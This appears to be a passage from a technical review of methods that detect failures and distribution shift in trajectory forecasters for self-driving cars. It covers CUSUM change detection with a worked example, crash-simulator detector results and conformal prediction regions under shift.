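Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 2,568 hand-labelled prediction windows from nuPlan. Only 3.5% contained an error that mattered to the plan.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with predicted costs | 94.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 86.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
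| Likelihood of the observed motion | 69.3% | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The error rates are for each detector's best threshold. Because real failures are rare, these rates imply that about 28% of the cost-based detector's alarms were correct, compared with 6% of the likelihood detector's. In collision-free recordings of human drivers, the likelihood detector flagged 58.5% of the windows, and the cost-based detector flagged between 5.4% and 6.4%, depending on its setting.

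The likelihood detector was at a disadvantage because it flags any surprising motion, while the labels marked only harmful surprises. Time to collision does not use the forecaster's predictions and still reaches 86.4%, so most of the gain over the likelihood detector comes simply from considering danger to the car.

A similar test is possible on Argoverse 1, which marks the self-driving car in every scene. A tester could count a forecast as a failure only if the focal vehicle came much closer to the self-driving car than predicted, then check whether those scenes have higher OOD scores than the rest. The recording can't show what would have happened if the self-driving car had followed a different plan, but the test would at least exclude errors on the far side of the junction.

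### Watching errors over time

A car that drives for an hour produces thousands of forecasts and can later compare each one with what happened. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, use this stream of errors to detect the moment when driving conditions change. Their cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total W:

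Wₜ = max(Wₜ₋₁ + log[g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)], 0)

Here eₜ is the latest forecast error, f is the distribution of errors in familiar driving, and g is their distribution after the change. The total W rises when an error is more likely under g than under f, and falls when it is less likely. W never drops below zero, so a long stretch of familiar driving doesn't delay a later alarm. The car raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

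Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and their mean is 1 metre in familiar driving and 2 metres after conditions change. The logarithm then simplifies to eₜ − 1.5. The change occurs at step 5, and the threshold is 3.

| Step | Error | Added to the total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 m | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 m | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 m | +0.4 | 0.4 |
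| 4 | 1.0 m | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 m | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 m | +0.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.6 m | +0.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.9 m | +1.4 | 3.0 (alarm) |

A rule that flagged every error above 2 metres would have raised an alarm at step 5, but it would also raise false alarms on 16% of familiar steps. CUSUM raises an alarm only after several suspicious errors in a short time. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, the change came at step 490 and its total passed a threshold of 7 at step 504.

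Reducing false alarms adds little delay. For a false-alarm rate of at most α per step, the threshold is |log α|, and the delay is roughly this threshold divided by the average growth of the total after the change. In the example, where the total grows by 0.5 per step, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 steps gives a delay of about 14 steps. Allowing one per 36,000 steps, which is one an hour at ten errors a second, gives about 21. These figures assume independent errors, but forecasts made a tenth of a second apart cover almost the same future, so a real car would need a higher threshold.

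The rule also requires a guess at g, since nobody knows the errors in a new city beforehand. Guo and colleagues suggest shifting f by a fixed amount κ. In their test, where the true shift was 2.5, the rule worked with κ = 1 and failed with κ = 5 and κ = 10. This is expected if f is a bell curve, because after a true shift η the total then grows on average in proportion to κ(η − κ/2), which is positive only if κ is less than 2η. A small κ therefore still works for large shifts, but the rule can miss the change entirely if κ is too large.

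#### Errors that rise and fall in familiar traffic

Forecast errors also change during ordinary driving. Guo and Su (2025) found in *Dynamic Aware* that errors alternate between a low and a high mode, and that simple quantities such as speed or the number of road users don't reveal the switch. One mode can last a long time on motorways, while the modes alternate quickly at city junctions. A rule with a single model of normal errors can wrongly flag a busy junction as a change in conditions, so Guo and Su estimate the current mode and use a separate threshold for each mode.

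The 2026 method by Guo and Su compares pairs of successive errors instead of single errors, because the pairs also show how often the mode switches. It measures how much the pairs in a block of 50 errors differ from those in familiar driving, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total. The table gives AUROCs for motorway traffic (NGSIM), mixed city traffic (nuScenes) and dense traffic in Beijing (ApolloScape).

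| Monitor | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, one error at a time | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| CUSUM with two error modes | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| Pairs of errors, 2026 method | 93% | 89% | 84% |

Guo and Su give the mixture the same name as Wiederer and colleagues' detector, but the two tests differ. Every monitor in Guo and Su's comparison received only the stream of forecast errors, so their mixture had no latent features to use. Its 62 to 74% therefore can't be compared with the 56.8% on Shifts. Both methods that accumulate evidence over time beat the mixture on all three datasets, which supports that approach.

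Guo and Su created artificial shifts with a method designed to mislead forecasters, moving the observed positions by up to 1 metre and by about half a metre on average. Speeds and accelerations stayed within the normal range, yet the average ADE rose 148%, from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. Monitoring forecast errors easily detects shifts chosen to increase them. On Shifts, the new cities raised HiVT\*'s weighted ADE by only 20%. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift in the mean, so a 20% increase would take about 55 times as long to detect as a 148% increase.

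The 2026 method's reported delay of about 17.5 steps is shorter than one block of 50 errors, so the tested version presumably used overlapping blocks. Guo and Su give this delay for an average time to a false alarm of "2". That number is probably on a logarithmic scale, because a monitor that raised a false alarm every two steps on average would be useless.

#### Waiting for the truth

All these monitors have a delay that the tables leave out. The full error of a five-second forecast is known only five seconds later, when a car at 50 km/h has travelled 69 metres. An engineer can use the error after the first second instead, but early errors are smaller and carry less information. Error monitoring therefore suits lasting conditions, such as heavy snow or an unfamiliar district, but it can't warn that a single car is about to turn unexpectedly.

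The gradient score reduces the wait by using a forecast whose outcome the car has already observed. Its successive values could also be added up in a cumulative sum, but the recordings in Shifts and Argoverse are too short to test this properly.

### Crashes in a simulator

De Vita and colleagues tested the gradient score on failures of a whole driving system. They trained a driving program in a simple highway simulator, separately for merging, intersections and roundabouts. For each task, they recorded 10,000 episodes without a collision and trained the decoder to predict the last second (five time steps) of each observed track. They then tested the score on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a crash, computing it one second before impact.

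| Detector | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |
| Isolation forest | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |
| Gradient score | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

These AUROCs are far above the 71% on Shifts, and much of the difference comes from the labels. Every positive example in the simulator is a moment just before a crash, when two vehicles are probably already close and on conflicting paths, whereas a positive example on Shifts can be a parked car on a quiet street. The simulator's training episodes exclude every crash, while Moscow's traffic includes most of what happens in Tel Aviv. Simulated cars also follow fairly simple rules, so a decoder can learn to predict them precisely, and small deviations produce large gradients.

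The choice of moments to score may also have helped the detector. De Vita and colleagues specify the moment they score in crash episodes but not in safe ones. If crashes tend to happen in the middle of an intersection and the safe scores come from the approach, a detector could succeed by recognising the intersection. A fair comparison would use safe moments in which vehicles are as close together as they are in the crash moments.

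One second of warning helps, but a car travelling at 50 km/h on dry asphalt that brakes as hard as possible for that second still hits at about 25 km/h. False alarms are the larger problem. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 96% catches about 80% of crashes at a 5% false-alarm rate. If one moment in 10,000 came just before a crash, the car would brake for about 625 false alarms for every crash the detector caught.

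### Conformal prediction under shift

A planner can keep clear of a region around a forecast instead of deciding whether to trust it. Conformal prediction sets the size of that region from past errors. Suppose the 900th smallest endpoint error among 999 held-out forecasts is 4 metres. A circle with a radius of 4 metres around the next predicted endpoint then has at least a 90% probability of containing the true endpoint, however poor the forecaster is.

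This guarantee requires the new forecast to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have been any of them. A move from Moscow to Tel Aviv breaks this condition. If errors follow an exponential distribution and all rise by 20%, the circle contains the true endpoint only 85% of the time. If they rise by 40%, as the final error of the single behavioural-cloning network did, this falls to 81%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes corrections that enlarge the region in advance, but they need a known limit on how far the new distribution can differ from the old one, which an engineer doesn't have before driving in the new city.

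Online methods adjust the region during the drive. *CUQDS*, by Huang, He and Miao (2025), is meant for benchmarks such as Argoverse and adds two parts to an existing forecaster. A Gaussian process models the forecaster's output and its uncertainty, with an extra loss term that reduces this uncertainty during training. A conformal controller then recalibrates the uncertainty as new data arrive.

Adaptive conformal inference, which *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies to safety checks, shows how such a correction can work. The method has a target miss rate α, such as 10%, and a working value αₜ that sets the size of the region:

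αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

errₜ is 1 if the true position fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of the adjustment. With λ = 0.05, one miss lowers αₜ from 10% to 5.5%, so the next circle uses the 94.5th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th. Each success raises αₜ by half a percentage point, and nine successes cancel one miss. The long-run miss rate approaches the target even when the data aren't exchangeable.

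αₜ is also a simple shift monitor, because it keeps a running count of misses. If it stays well below 10%, errors have become larger than they were in the calibration data. Like CUSUM, it has to wait for the true outcome.

An average of 90% can hide poor results for the vehicles that matter. If half of the vehicles are parked and always inside their circles, the moving ones can miss 20% of the time and the average will still be 90%. Argoverse 1 is also hard to use for testing an online method, which needs a sequence, because its scenes are separate recordings. A tester could play scenes from Pittsburgh followed by scenes from Miami, but this abrupt change is easier to detect than a gradual one.

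Recorded data also can't show how other drivers respond to a more careful car. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a planner drives differently once it starts using conformal regions, so the road users around it also behave differently and the old calibration becomes out of date. It proposes driving with the new regions, collecting new tracks and recalibrating, then repeating this until the regions stop changing.
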